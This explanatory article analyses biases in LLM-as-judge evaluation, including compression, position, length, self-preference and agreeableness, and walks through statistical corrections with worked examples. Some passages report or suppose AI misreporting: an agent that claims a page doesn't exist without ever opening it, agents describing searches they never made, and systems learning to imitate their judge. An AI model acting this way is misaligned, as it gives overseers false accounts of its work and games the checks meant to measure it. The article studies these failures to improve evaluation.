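The trained model won under both judges and at every level of difficulty. But the second judge scored the trained model 0.121 lower than the first did, and the untrained model only 0.016 lower, so the lead shrank by 0.105, or 39%. We would expect this from a judge that is harsher on better work, but the first judge may have been too generous to the trained model.

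Schmidgall and colleagues also compared the main judge with psychiatrists. In 60 pairs of interviews, psychiatrists played the patients, and other psychiatrists scored the transcripts without knowing which model had conducted each interview. The scoring psychiatrists rated the trained model higher in 46 pairs, and the LLM judge did so in 55. The trained model's lead was about twice as large under the LLM judge, relative to how much each rater's scores varied from pair to pair.

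The psychiatrists and the judge both favored the trained model overall, but they often disagreed on individual pairs of interviews. They agreed on 41 of the 60 pairs (68%), always in favor of the trained model. That is slightly below the 72% agreement we would expect by chance, given how often each favored the trained model. A judge can therefore pick the right winner over a whole test and still be unreliable on a single case.

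Reporting the human scores along with both judges' scores is good practice because it lets a reader assess which system won separately from how much it won by. All three sets of scores support the conclusion that training helped. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the score rose by 92% under one judge and by 59% under the other. A reader who saw only the first judge's scores would have had no reason to doubt that training nearly doubled performance.

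### When to trust the order but not the margin

A reader can usually trust the order of two systems when the gap between their scores is much larger than the noise, the same judge scored both under the same rule, and a different judge or human graders also ranked the same system first. These conditions can hold even if the judge's slope isn't 1. The size of the gap does depend on the slope, so a reader needs better evidence to trust it, such as human scores at the quality levels of both systems.

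The rule also has to measure what the reader cares about. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 14.5-point lead over DeepSeek under strict matching was much larger than the noise, but it doesn't show that Gemini's answers about financial regulation were more often correct, because the program also penalized answers for their format.

When two systems are closely matched, a small difference in how the judge treats them can change the winner. Suppose a judge deducts 3 more points from one system because of its writing style. If that system's true lead is 20 points, it still wins by 17, but if its true lead is 2 points, it loses by 1.

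Compression makes this problem more common. If a judge has a slope of 0.2, a true lead of 10 points becomes a lead of 2, and the same 3-point penalty reverses it. Two systems with nearly equal scores may therefore differ a lot in quality, and the lower-scoring one could be better.

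## Which other judge errors can create or hide a difference?

Like severity, other judge errors cancel out if they shift both systems' scores equally, and change the gap if they shift one system's score more. If system B is truly 5 points better but the judge overrates only system A by 5 points, the two systems appear tied. If the systems are equally good and the judge overrates only B, B appears to be better.

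### Position and length

Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Suppose 20% of a judge's verdicts go to whichever answer comes first, and B wins 60% of the rest.

| Order of the answers | B's measured win rate |
|---|---|
| Random, or each system first half the time | 58% |
| B always first | 68% |
| B always second | 48% |

If a judge favors an answer because of its position, always showing the two systems in the same order can exaggerate the better system's lead or make it lose. Balancing the order spreads this bias equally across both systems, so it only pulls the win rate toward 50%.

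Zheng and colleagues reported position bias in 2023, and newer judges still have it. *Reliability without Validity*, an audit of 21 judges and about 541,000 judgments, found severe position bias even in judges that gave consistent verdicts when rerun. A judge that always picks the first answer, for example, gives the same verdict on every rerun.

tianpan.co's *Your LLM Judge Has a Length Bias, a Position Bias* (2026) describes a 2024 study of six judges in which position bias was strongest when the two answers were close in quality. Balancing the order therefore matters most for similar systems. Position bias can't explain the small gaps in the chemical process study, because that judge scored each design separately.

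Length bias is harder to balance because length is part of the output. Longer answers are often more complete, so a judge may learn to treat length as a sign of quality and reward padding. Suppose a judge scores answers on a 100-point scale and adds one point for every 100 words. The bonus cancels if both systems write equally long answers, but if B is 4 points better and A writes 400 words more, their scores tie.

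A judge can also look accurate while relying on such surface features. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), classifiers that ignored the quality they were supposed to assess reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets. If the labels were evenly split between two options, guessing would reproduce 50%. Moderate agreement with reference labels is therefore weak evidence that a judge has assessed the content, though this result doesn't measure length bias.

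### Harsh judges and self-preference

In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer the 80 MT-Bench questions and then score all the answers, including their own, from 1 to 10. Each column in the next table gives one judge's average scores.

| System | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
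| Gemini | 8.02 | 8.98 | 8.20 | 9.88 | 8.68 | 8.75 |
| GPT | 7.91 | 8.81 | 8.67 | 9.71 | 8.49 | 8.72 |
| Claude | 7.96 | 9.06 | 7.91 | 9.62 | 8.52 | 8.61 |
| Llama | 7.87 | 8.71 | 6.90 | 8.58 | 7.26 | 7.87 |
| Qwen | 8.02 | 8.39 | 6.09 | 7.16 | 5.99 | 7.13 |
| Judge's average | 7.96 | 8.79 | 7.55 | 8.99 | 7.79 | 8.22 |
| Gemini's lead over Qwen | 0.00 | 0.59 | 2.11 | 2.72 | 2.69 | 1.62 |

If researchers pick one of these judges at random, the choice of judge accounts for more than 94% of the variance in a system's average score. That figure applies to one system's score, not to the gap between two systems. Part of the variance comes from judges' general harshness or leniency, which cancels out of the gap when the same judge scores both systems.

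The published averages imply that about 60% of the variance between judges comes from differences that are the same for every system, which cancel when systems are compared. The other 40% varies from system to system and doesn't cancel. On MindEval, a mental health support benchmark that Zhu and colleagues also used, the split is about 55% to 45%.

The last row shows how much this second part matters, since Gemini's lead over Qwen is 2.72 points under one judge and zero under another. Average harshness is again a poor predictor of compression. The most lenient judge, Gemini, gives the largest gap, while Qwen, whose average is near the middle, gives none. A judge's harshness can also vary by benchmark, as Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

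Some of the uneven error looks like self-preference, a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs. A judge may give higher scores to a style that resembles its own, and it may fail to detect mistakes that it would also make. Self-preference seems to have changed the winner when GPT-5.2 compared itself with Gemini. GPT-5.2 scored itself 0.47 points above Gemini, while the other four judges scored it 0.11 to 0.19 points below.

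On MindEval, self-preference seems to have widened a real lead. Claude scored itself 1.45 points above GPT-5.2 on a five-point scale. Claude's average lead under the other four judges was 0.26 points, though three of them still ranked it first.

Qwen's scores are weaker evidence of self-preference than they seem. Qwen ties for first place in its own scoring but comes last overall, which Zhu and colleagues consider consistent with self-preference. But Qwen gives all five systems between 7.87 and 8.02. A judge that compresses scores this much will overrate whichever system is weakest, and here that is Qwen itself. Llama doesn't fit simple self-preference either, since its scores exceed the panel's average by more for Qwen (1.26 points) than for itself (0.84). No human scored the answers, so we can't check any of these judges against a better reference.

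Self-preference also affects evaluations of scientific work. *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested eight LLMs on 50 tasks that involve data from individual cells. Three of them, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 beta, also served as judges. They tended to score their own outputs higher when judging whether an agent had looked up documentation at the right moments. Agreement between the judges was also lowest on this measure, though it was still 90%.

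The researchers averaged the three judges' scores and, for this measure, gave a 20% weight to experts' scores on a subset of 13 tasks. This reduces the judges' bias toward themselves but doesn't remove it. If each judge overrates itself by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging reduces the error to 0.1 and the experts' share reduces it to 0.08, which is still an unearned advantage over the five LLMs that weren't judges.

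The main conclusions were the same with one judge as with three, but this is a weak test of the bias. LLM judges determined at most a quarter of the total score, and the measure where self-preference was clearest determined a tenth, so an undeserved 0.1 on that measure would raise the total by only 0.01. The low weight protected the overall ranking, which is a good reason to rely on measured results where they exist.

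A system that learns what the judge rewards can also benefit, even if it doesn't share a model with the judge. The University of New Hampshire's *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* warns that evaluations of search systems lose their meaning once the systems learn to imitate the judge. The chemical process study carries a similar risk, because its evaluation agent graded designs that its own scores had helped to select.

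### When one impression drives every dimension

Some judges show so much halo that their scores on different criteria are nearly interchangeable. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), four judges compared answers on Arena-Hard for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. In one of the two sets of models, the average rank correlation across judges was above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

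If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.93, a single common factor would account for

(1 + 4 × 0.93) / 5 = 94%

of their variance. A system that leads on all five criteria would then have won something closer to one test than five. Some correlation is natural, but correctness and style are different enough that such a high figure is suspicious.

An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), found that the criteria merged less completely in 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o. Correctness, completeness and style had loadings of 0.81, 0.84 and 0.81 on one factor (a loading is the correlation between a score and the factor). Safety and conciseness remained fairly separate, with loadings of only 0.10 and −0.10.

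If the judge's impression reflects average quality, merging moves points between dimensions but doesn't change the overall lead, as in the earlier example of halo. If the impression comes from style, the error differs between systems. Suppose A deserves 80 for correctness and 60 for style, while B deserves 60 and 80. A judge that bases half of its correctness score on style will give both systems 70 for correctness, which hides A's 20-point lead on the dimension that probably matters most.

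Merging may also occur across benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared the results of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Whether benchmarks used an LLM judge predicted which ones gave similar results better than the concepts they were supposed to measure did. Replacing the default judge on four benchmarks barely changed this finding, so it doesn't seem to depend on the particular judge model. Two LLM-judged benchmarks that favor the same system may therefore provide less independent evidence than their names suggest.

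Feuer and colleagues also found that a judge's scores on individual criteria often failed to explain its overall verdict. They left 26% of the variance in the verdict unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B with its reasoning turned off. Both models are small or old by current standards. But with a judge like DeepSeek-R1-32B, averaging the criterion scores could produce a different winner than asking for an overall verdict. Tian and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating their overall score with a fixed formula.

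In Feuer and colleagues' test, scoring the criteria one at a time changed the scores considerably but left the models in the same order. Separate scoring may therefore make the score for each criterion more informative without changing which system ranks first.

### Plausible answers that are wrong

Agreeableness bias is a judge's tendency to accept what it is shown. The lenient judges of feedback on student programs, mentioned earlier, had this bias.

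A judge that accepts wrong answers at the same rate for both systems inflates the worse system's score more, because that system has more wrong answers. Suppose a judge accepts 96% of correct answers and 75% of wrong ones, roughly as those judges did.

| | System A | System B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Correct answers accepted | 57.6% | 76.8% | |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 15% | |
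| Measured pass rate | 87.6% | 91.8% | 4.2 points |

A gets 30 points of undeserved credit and B gets 15, so most of B's lead disappears. No preference for A is necessary.

A judge may also accept a wrong answer because it has no way to check the facts. *GroundEval* (Flynt, 2026) gives an example from simulated company records. An AI agent had to find out whether an employee was involved in creating a certain page on a certain date. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and reported that it didn't exist. The agent's answer was fluent and cited other records that seemed relevant.

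Two LLM judges, Kimi-K2.6 and ChatGPT-5.5, gave this wrong answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1. Kimi even credited the agent with checking all the activity on that date. Flynt's program, which compared the answer with the records, gave it 0. An agent that opened the page and answered correctly could have scored at most 0.10 higher with Kimi and 0.15 higher with ChatGPT.

The judges saw only the question and the agent's written answer, not the correct answer or the log of the files that the agent opened. A human with the same information might have made the same mistake. Flynt chose this single case to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from it how often judges fail this way. But it shows why a stricter prompt may not help. A strict judge could mark down every answer it can't verify, but it still couldn't distinguish the agent that did the search from the one that only described it.

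Missing evidence can also make the worse system score higher. If one agent confidently describes searches it never made, and another admits that it couldn't find a file, the judge may prefer the first.

### Comparing scores from different studies

A judge's general harshness cancels only if the same judge scores both systems under the same instructions, so it doesn't cancel when a researcher takes one system's score from another paper. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that changing the rating scale alone shifted judges' measured bias by up to 0.93 points on sentiment and toxicity ratings.

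Using the same prompt with a different judge doesn't solve this, because judges react differently to prompts. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* compared four judges and nine prompting strategies, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning, in 27 languages. The combination of judge and strategy explained more of the variation in scores than the strategy alone did.

One strategy was to translate the judge's instructions into the language of the text. On a scale from 1 to 5, this raised the average score Gemma 3 gave by 0.83 points and lowered the average Aya Expanse gave by 0.32. Without the strategy, Gemma's scores were unusually low on some tasks, which may explain part of its large increase. On translations that involved African languages, the strategy gave Gemma its highest correlation with human scores (0.46) and Aya its lowest (0.22).

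The shifts also depended on the language. With translated instructions, Aya's average fell by 2.16 points for Yoruba but rose by 0.22 for Spanish. Much of this should cancel if two systems write in the same language, but it won't if one is tested in Yoruba and the other in Spanish.

This study shows that prompts can move scores unevenly across judges and languages. It does not show how often prompts change the ranking of systems under one judge, because most of its texts were human-written references, not outputs from competing systems.

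### Rotating the judges

Zhu and colleagues propose a method called CyclicJudge to correct for differences between judges. Researchers shuffle the questions and assign the judges in turn, so that each judge scores the same number of responses. The judges' average deviations from the panel then cancel. With five judges and five responses per question, each judge scores one response to each question, which takes the same number of judgments as having one judge score all five.

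Zhu and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench by repeatedly sampling from their full set of scores. The next table shows how often each method's top-ranked system differed from the one the full panel preferred.

| Use of five judge calls per question | Different winner |
|---|---|
| One judge scores five responses | 51% |
| A random judge scores each of five responses | 33% |
| All five judges score one response | 27% |
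| Five judges take turns on five responses | 20% |

Rotation does better than having all five judges score one response because it covers more of the system's outputs, and better than random assignment because no judge gets more than its share by luck. With 50 calls per question, rotation produced a different winner in 0.2% of the samples, while a single judge still did so about half the time.

These error rates are high partly because the panel's top two systems, Gemini and GPT-5.2, differ by only 0.03 points. Choosing the wrong one would hardly matter to most users. On MindEval, where the panel's winner had a clearer lead, a single judge chose a different winner in 20% of the samples, while all three multi-judge methods always chose the panel's winner.

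Rotation makes the results match the panel's average, which may be wrong. If every judge on the panel rewards long answers, so will the average. Self-preference may also remain. When all the competing systems serve as judges, each gets some benefit from its own vote, but a system outside the panel gets none.

A panel of similar judges also offers less protection than its size suggests. After adjusting for how judges use the scale, Anand found that judges from different model families disagreed 2.17 times as much as judges from the same family. Five versions of one model are therefore likely to share many errors. Judges from different families can also share an error if they lack the same information. Alternating between the two judges in Flynt's example would have given the agent's wrong answer an average score of about 0.88.

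## How can compression be detected and corrected?

To detect compression, researchers need outputs that they know differ in quality, so they can check how much of that difference appears in the scores. They can then correct the scores with human labels, extract finer scores from the same judge, or ask the judge to compare outputs instead of scoring them.

### Making a system worse on purpose

One way to get outputs of known quality is to damage a system. Researchers can then see how far its scores fall. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) did this with customer-service agents in *GAUGE*. An LLM played the customer, and mostly automatic checks then determined whether the agent had completed the task. The agent was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 12 configurations, all with the same prompt and tools. Four had crippling limits, such as an output-length cap that cut off the agent's messages.

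One LLM judge saw the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and scored policy adherence and task resolution from 1 to 7. A second judge saw only the conversation and scored how satisfied a customer would feel. Three people also rated satisfaction for a sample of conversations. The next table compares the three best configurations with the four crippled ones, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

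| | Best | Crippled | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 0.66 | 0.05 | |
| Judge that saw the task | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Judge of satisfaction | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Human satisfaction | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.14 |

The first judge's scores reflected about 55% of the drop in success. This estimate is rough because a score of 1 out of 7 doesn't necessarily mean that an agent never succeeds.

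The satisfaction scores barely fell, which may be correct, since a conversation can feel pleasant even if the agent achieves nothing. One crippled agent ran out of steps before it could finish any task, yet the satisfaction judge gave it an average of 4.87 out of 7, tied for the highest of the 12 configurations. Rescaling these scores to spread them out wouldn't make them measure task success.

The slope also depends on which systems the researchers compare. Bodhwani and colleagues tested 25 other agents, built from 14 models. The average judge score rose from 1.93 for the weakest agent, which completed 28% of its tasks, to 5.00 for the strongest, which completed 87%. That is a slope of 0.87. But among the nine agents that completed at least 74%, scores didn't rise with success. One version of GPT-5.4 completed 74% and scored 5.51, half a point more than the strongest agent. A test that uses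 only badly broken systems can therefore overstate how well a judge compares good ones.

When two agents' success rates differed by less than 10 percentage points, the main judge, Claude Opus 4.8, preferred the less successful one in 31% of pairs. For larger differences, it did so in less than 1%. Averaging four judges didn't help with the close pairs, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Declining to rank pairs whose scores were too close halved the error rate to 14.8%, but left more than half of the close pairs unranked.

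Planted faults can also test a metric when nobody can measure success directly. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested metrics that rate how faithfully an LLM plays a human user. They replayed each real session twice, once normally and once with a fault. In one test, they told the simulated user to approve broken work. They subtracted the faulty replay's score from the normal one's. A metric detects the fault if the 95% confidence interval for the average difference lies entirely above zero.

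Four existing sets of metrics detected six, six, five and none of the ten faults. The researchers' own set detected all ten, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because they developed it in response to the gaps they had found. Some existing metrics moved in the wrong direction. When the simulated user approved broken work, the best metric in one set favored the normal replay in only 41% of pairs.

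This test shows whether a metric responds to a fault, but not whether it responds enough. With enough pairs, a judge that shows only a hundredth of the true difference would still pass. To measure compression, researchers also need to know the size of the difference they created. For process designs, they could raise a converged design's energy use by known amounts and see how far the judge's economics score falls.

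### Signs of compression in ordinary scores

Researchers can also look for compression in scores they already have. Each of the following signs has another possible explanation.

| What to plot or count | Sign of compression | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of individual scores | Most scores fall on a few values | The outputs are similar |
| Ties between outputs with a known winner | Many ties | The judge can't tell the outputs apart |
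| Judge's scores against human scores | A slope below 1 | Errors in the human scores flatten the line |

A histogram of scores would have revealed the compression in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, where two judges gave even the rejected responses averages between 7 and 8 out of 10. The paper also reports how often each judge gave a higher score to the response that GPT-4 preferred, with and without ties counted as agreement. The difference between these two figures is the tie rate.

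| Judge | Scale | Ties | Agreement with GPT-4, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 5 | 42.5% | 87% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1 to 10 | 27.1% | 84% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 5 | 69.0% | 55% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1 to 10 | 33.8% | 52% |

The finer scale reduced ties for both judges, but only Llama's extra decisions seem to have been informative. Its agreements with GPT-4 rose by 11.1 percentage points and its disagreements by 4.3, so about 72% of the extra decisions matched GPT-4's. InternLM's agreements rose by 17.4 points and its disagreements by 17.8, about the split that random choices would produce. If a finer scale replaces ties with random choices, the judge probably lacks the information to separate the outputs.

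The third plot needs accurate human scores, ideally at least two per output, for the reasons given in the discussion of essays. A separate plot for each type of task is also useful. In *GAUGE*, one judge's average scores for the agents spanned 4.56 points on retail tasks but only 2.03 on airline tasks, although success rates were about equally spread in both. A single slope for all tasks would have hidden this difference.

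### Why adding a constant isn't enough

If a judge scores 30 points below human graders, adding 30 points to every score corrects its severity but leaves the gap between two systems unchanged. For example, the earlier judge with a slope of 0.5 gave systems A and B 30 and 35 points instead of 60 and 70. Adding 30 points raises these scores to 60 and 65, so the gap is still 5 points instead of 10.

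| Correction | A | B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 35 | 5 |
| Add 32.5 to both | 62.5 | 67.5 | 5 |
| Divide both by 0.5 | 60 | 70 | 10 |

In the linear model, the full correction subtracts the fixed shift a and divides by the slope b. Division magnifies the noise along with the gap, so with b = 0.5, a gap of 5 ± 3 becomes 10 ± 6. Uncertainty about the slope adds further error. If b could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, a measured gap of 5 could mean a true gap of 8.3 to 12.5, even without other noise.

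Researchers can also undercorrect by fitting a line that predicts quality from the judge's score. Suppose quality varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the judge halves every difference and adds noise with a standard deviation of 5. Half of the variance in its scores is then noise, so the line that best predicts quality from a score has a slope of 1, while undoing the halving requires a slope of 2. The fitted line is right for estimating the quality of a single output. But averaging many scores removes most of the noise and leaves the halving, so applying the line to A's and B's averages would leave the gap at 5. To compare systems, researchers should instead fit a line that predicts the judge's score from quality, and then invert it.

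### Correcting a pass rate

For judges that pass or fail outputs, the correction inverts the formula derived earlier:

share of good outputs = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and originally served to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from outputs that both people and the judge have assessed. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 66% of a system's outputs, the corrected share is

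(0.66 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.36 / 0.6 = 60%.

The divisor is the judge's slope. As it shrinks, errors in the pass rate and in the two measured rates have a larger effect. If p is the pass rate, θ the corrected share, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Here n is the number of outputs that only the judge assessed, while m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of good and bad outputs with human labels. The next table shows the margin for four invented judges when n is 1,000, m₁ and m₀ are 100 each, and 60% of the system's outputs are good.

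| Sensitivity | Specificity | Divisor | Raw pass rate | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 58% | 60% ± 7 |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 66% | 60% ± 10 |
| 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 58% | 60% ± 24 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 56% | 60% ± 76 |

The last judge's raw pass rate is only four points off, but the correction shows that it provides almost no information about the system.

People could instead ignore the judge and label 200 randomly chosen outputs from the system, which would give a margin of error of about 7 points, as good as the best judge in the table. The formulas from Lee and colleagues imply that a judge equally good at recognizing good and bad outputs must be right at least 85% of the time before the correction can beat direct labeling, even with unlimited judged outputs. None of the seven judges they tested on human votes from Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini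 was on AlpacaEval, an easier task. Collecting labels for the correction makes more sense if researchers can reuse them for many systems.

Using the same error rates for both systems is risky, though, if the judge's actual rates differ between them. The correction then divides the measured gap by the slope, so a gap in the wrong direction gets bigger. In Fiedler's biology test, Gemma 3 was more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but its pass rate was about 12 points lower. One judge's slope was 0.53 for Qwen's answers and 0.18 for Gemma's. Dividing by 0.53 would increase Gemma's false deficit to about 23 points, and dividing by 0.18 would increase it to about 66.

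Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the slope separately for each system and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. In mathematics, the same judge's slopes differed by only 0.03, so sharing the labels was more defensible. But the interval for that difference ran from −0.14 to 0.08, and an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the slopes are equal.

### Letting the judge fill in for missing labels

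Prediction-powered inference doesn't require error rates. Researchers let the judge score everything, have people score a random sample, and add the average difference between the human and judge scores:

estimate = judge's average on the unlabeled outputs + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labeled ones.

Suppose the judge gives system A an average of 30 on its unlabeled outputs. On the labeled ones, the judge averages 31 and people average 61, a difference of 30, so the estimate is 30 + 30 = 60. For system B, the judge averages 35 on the unlabeled outputs. On the labeled ones, the judge averages 34 and people average 69, a difference of 35, so the estimate is 35 + 35 = 70. The estimated gap between the systems is the correct 10 points.

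This method corrects compression by adding a different constant to each system's score, so it needs labels from both systems. Applying a correction measured only on A to both systems would leave the gap at 5.

The labeled outputs must also be typical of those being estimated. Suppose researchers use a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and 75% of the outputs in their labeled set are good. The judge's two kinds of error cancel, so it also passes 75% and the correction is zero. If only 50% of a new system's outputs are good, the judge passes 60% of them and the estimate stays at 60%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the correct 50%, provided that the judge's error rates haven't changed. Lee and colleagues consider this a reason to prefer it when researchers reuse old labels. Labeling a new random sample from each system avoids problems from changes in either the share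 of good outputs or the judge's error rates.

A refinement called PPI++ controls how much the judge's scores count:

estimate = human average on the labeled outputs + w × (judge's average on the unlabeled outputs − judge's average on the labeled ones).

The weight w comes from the data. If the judge's scores don't help to predict the human scores, w falls to zero and the estimate is just the human average. If a judge halves every difference but adds no noise, w approaches 2 when most outputs are unlabeled, which undoes the compression. Noise, rather than compression, therefore limits how much the judge can help. With plenty of judged outputs, a correlation of r between the judge's scores and the human scores reduces the variance of the estimate by a fraction r². A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of human labels needed by at most a quarter, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by about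 four-fifths.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, using human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. They used 10% of the votes as labels, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. The judges predicted the votes poorly, with slopes between 0.14 and 0.46.

| Method | Width of the 90% interval for a win rate |
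|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.27 to 0.30 |

The Rogan–Gladen intervals cover most of the range from 0 to 1, so they are practically useless. PPI++ is much better, but the 41 to 49 human votes in each labeled set would alone give an interval only about 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so these judges apparently saved no human work.

For numerical scores, Chen and colleagues suggest fitting a curve that predicts the human score from the judge's score, then adding the average remaining error on the labeled outputs. The curve can allow for a judge that compresses only part of the scale. Adding the average error prevents the mistake described earlier, where a line that predicts single outputs' scores well shrinks the gap between systems.

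### Correcting several judges at once

Different judges often score different outputs, so a system may get a low average because it had harsh judges. A many-facet Rasch model estimates each output's quality and each judge's severity together. In the version in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026), which deals with summaries scored from 1 to 5, the probabilities of two neighboring scores follow

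log(probability of the higher score / probability of the lower score) = quality − severity − difficulty of the dimension − threshold.

The threshold is the bar for moving up from one score to the next. Suppose a summary has a quality of 2, the judge's severity is 0.5, the dimension's difficulty is 0.5, and the threshold between 3 and 4 is 1. The right side is then 0, so a 3 and a 4 are equally likely. If the judge were one unit more severe, a 3 would be about 2.7 times as likely as a 4.

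Unlike adding a constant to the scores, a statistical model of judge severity can separate a harsh judge from a difficult dimension. It also accounts for the limited room at the ends of the scale, where the same severity lowers the score by fewer points.

However, judges in this basic version differ only in severity, so a judge that compresses scores fits the model poorly. To detect compression, researchers have to check for poor fit or give each judge its own thresholds. Widely spaced thresholds are a sign of compression, because quality must rise a lot before the judge gives the next higher score.

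Thresholds can also show that a scale doesn't work. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, had nine LLMs answer ten questions about how hateful social media comments were. The threshold for "strongly agree" should be higher than the threshold for "agree". On the questions about dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds had no consistent order, so some responses were not the most likely choice at any level of hatefulness. The LLMs still agreed well with one another on violence (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement), so a check of agreement alone would have missed the problem. Merging neighboring responses can fix a disordered scale but makes it coarser.

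Sachdeva and Boudol also found that a scale built from the LLMs' answers ranked the comments in almost the same order as the human scale, with a correlation of 0.92. The spacing was less similar because the LLMs applied a much higher threshold to the most serious questions.

A more flexible approach is to use labeled examples to learn how best to combine the scores of several judges. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues, 2025) used ten judges, each scoring one aspect of a response. The average of their scores explained 49.8% of the variance in the reference scores, and the best learned combination explained 57.8%. Linear rescaling alone reached 54.4%, so it could account for more than half of the improvement.

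The learned combinations also performed well when the researchers made judges too strict, too generous or less likely to give extreme scores. The plain average explained up to 40% less of the variance under the same distortions. These distortions kept each judge's outputs in the same order, which probably made them easier to undo than a real change of prompt.

The learned combinations were much more vulnerable to bad labels. Compressing the reference scores from 0–10 to 2–8 did more damage than adding random noise, because the system learned to reproduce the compression. The reference scores came from an LLM playing 14 characters, such as a professor and a child, so it is unclear how well the method would predict real people's scores.

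### Finer scores from the same judge

Without labels, researchers can't measure a judge's slope, but they can sometimes recover distinctions that disappear when the judge picks a single number. *TrustJudge* uses the probability-weighted average described earlier. It also has the judge score on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 5, and converts the result back to the original scale.

With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, this reduced conflicts between pointwise scores and pairwise comparisons from 23.3% to 14.9% of pairs. Part of the improvement follows from the definition of a conflict, which includes tied scores when the pairwise comparison has a winner. Breaking these ties at random would remove about half of the conflicts they cause without adding any information.

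*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* provides a better test because its baseline breaks ties at random. The study compares three ways to read a rating from inside the judge:

- The **probability-weighted score** is the same kind of average that *TrustJudge* uses.
- The **probability of "yes"** comes from asking the judge whether the response is good.
- A **probe** is a small model trained to predict quality from the judge's internal activations.

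The first two methods matched or beat ordinary scores out of 10 at picking the better of two responses, with average gains of up to 5 percentage points. They failed completely for Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, because it didn't follow the new prompts. Probes still extracted useful information from Prometheus, but probes need labeled examples for training.

The probability of "yes" was much worse at matching reference ratings of single responses, because most of its values were close to 0 or 1. It can help to choose between two responses even when the gap between their values is not a sensible measure of how much they differ in quality.

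Probability-weighted scores don't guarantee correct spacing either. An average can't fall outside the range of the scores being averaged, so if the judge gives most of its probability to 7 and 8 for every response, the averages will all be in or near that range. They may rank the responses correctly, but researchers still need labels to measure how large the differences really are.

These methods also can't recover information that the judge never had. The satisfaction judge in *GAUGE* wasn't given the customer's task or the agent's actions. Reading its probabilities would give a more precise satisfaction score but wouldn't show whether the agent had changed the right order.

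A better rubric may help more than extra scoring. Anand scored answers to the same MT-Bench questions with a general 0-to-5 rubric and with the benchmark's own instructions, which use a 1-to-10 scale and include reference answers for some questions. Switching to the benchmark's instructions raised the share of score variance due to real differences between systems from 4.8% to 8.4%. It also reduced the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.8 with 30 questions from 18 to 3. Because the instructions differed in several ways, the comparison doesn't show how much the reference answers contributed, but they were the only change that gave the judge new information.

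### Asking which output is better

Pairwise comparison avoids having to decide how to space scores. Anand tested it by having four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, showing each pair in both orders.

To compare the two formats, Anand calculated how reliable one judge's ranking of systems could become with unlimited test questions. A reliability of 1 would mean that no biases specific to that judge affected the ranking.

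| Format | Highest possible reliability with one judge |
|---|---|
| Pointwise, all nine judges | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Pointwise, six current judges | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| Pairwise | 0.99 |

Pairwise comparison did best, but its advantage over current pointwise judges is much smaller than it appears from the first row. The pairwise test was small, and its systems ranged from GPT-3.5 to a much newer model, which makes them easier to rank. Even without the oldest models, though, the figure was 0.95 to 0.97.

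A judge that is highly reliable across such different systems may still be unable to separate similar ones. With one judge and balanced order, Anand estimates that the smallest detectable difference in win rate is 19.1 percentage points with 30 questions, 10.1 with 500 and 9.8 with 805. Adding more questions hardly helps after that, since the published variances imply a limit of about 9.2 points with unlimited questions.

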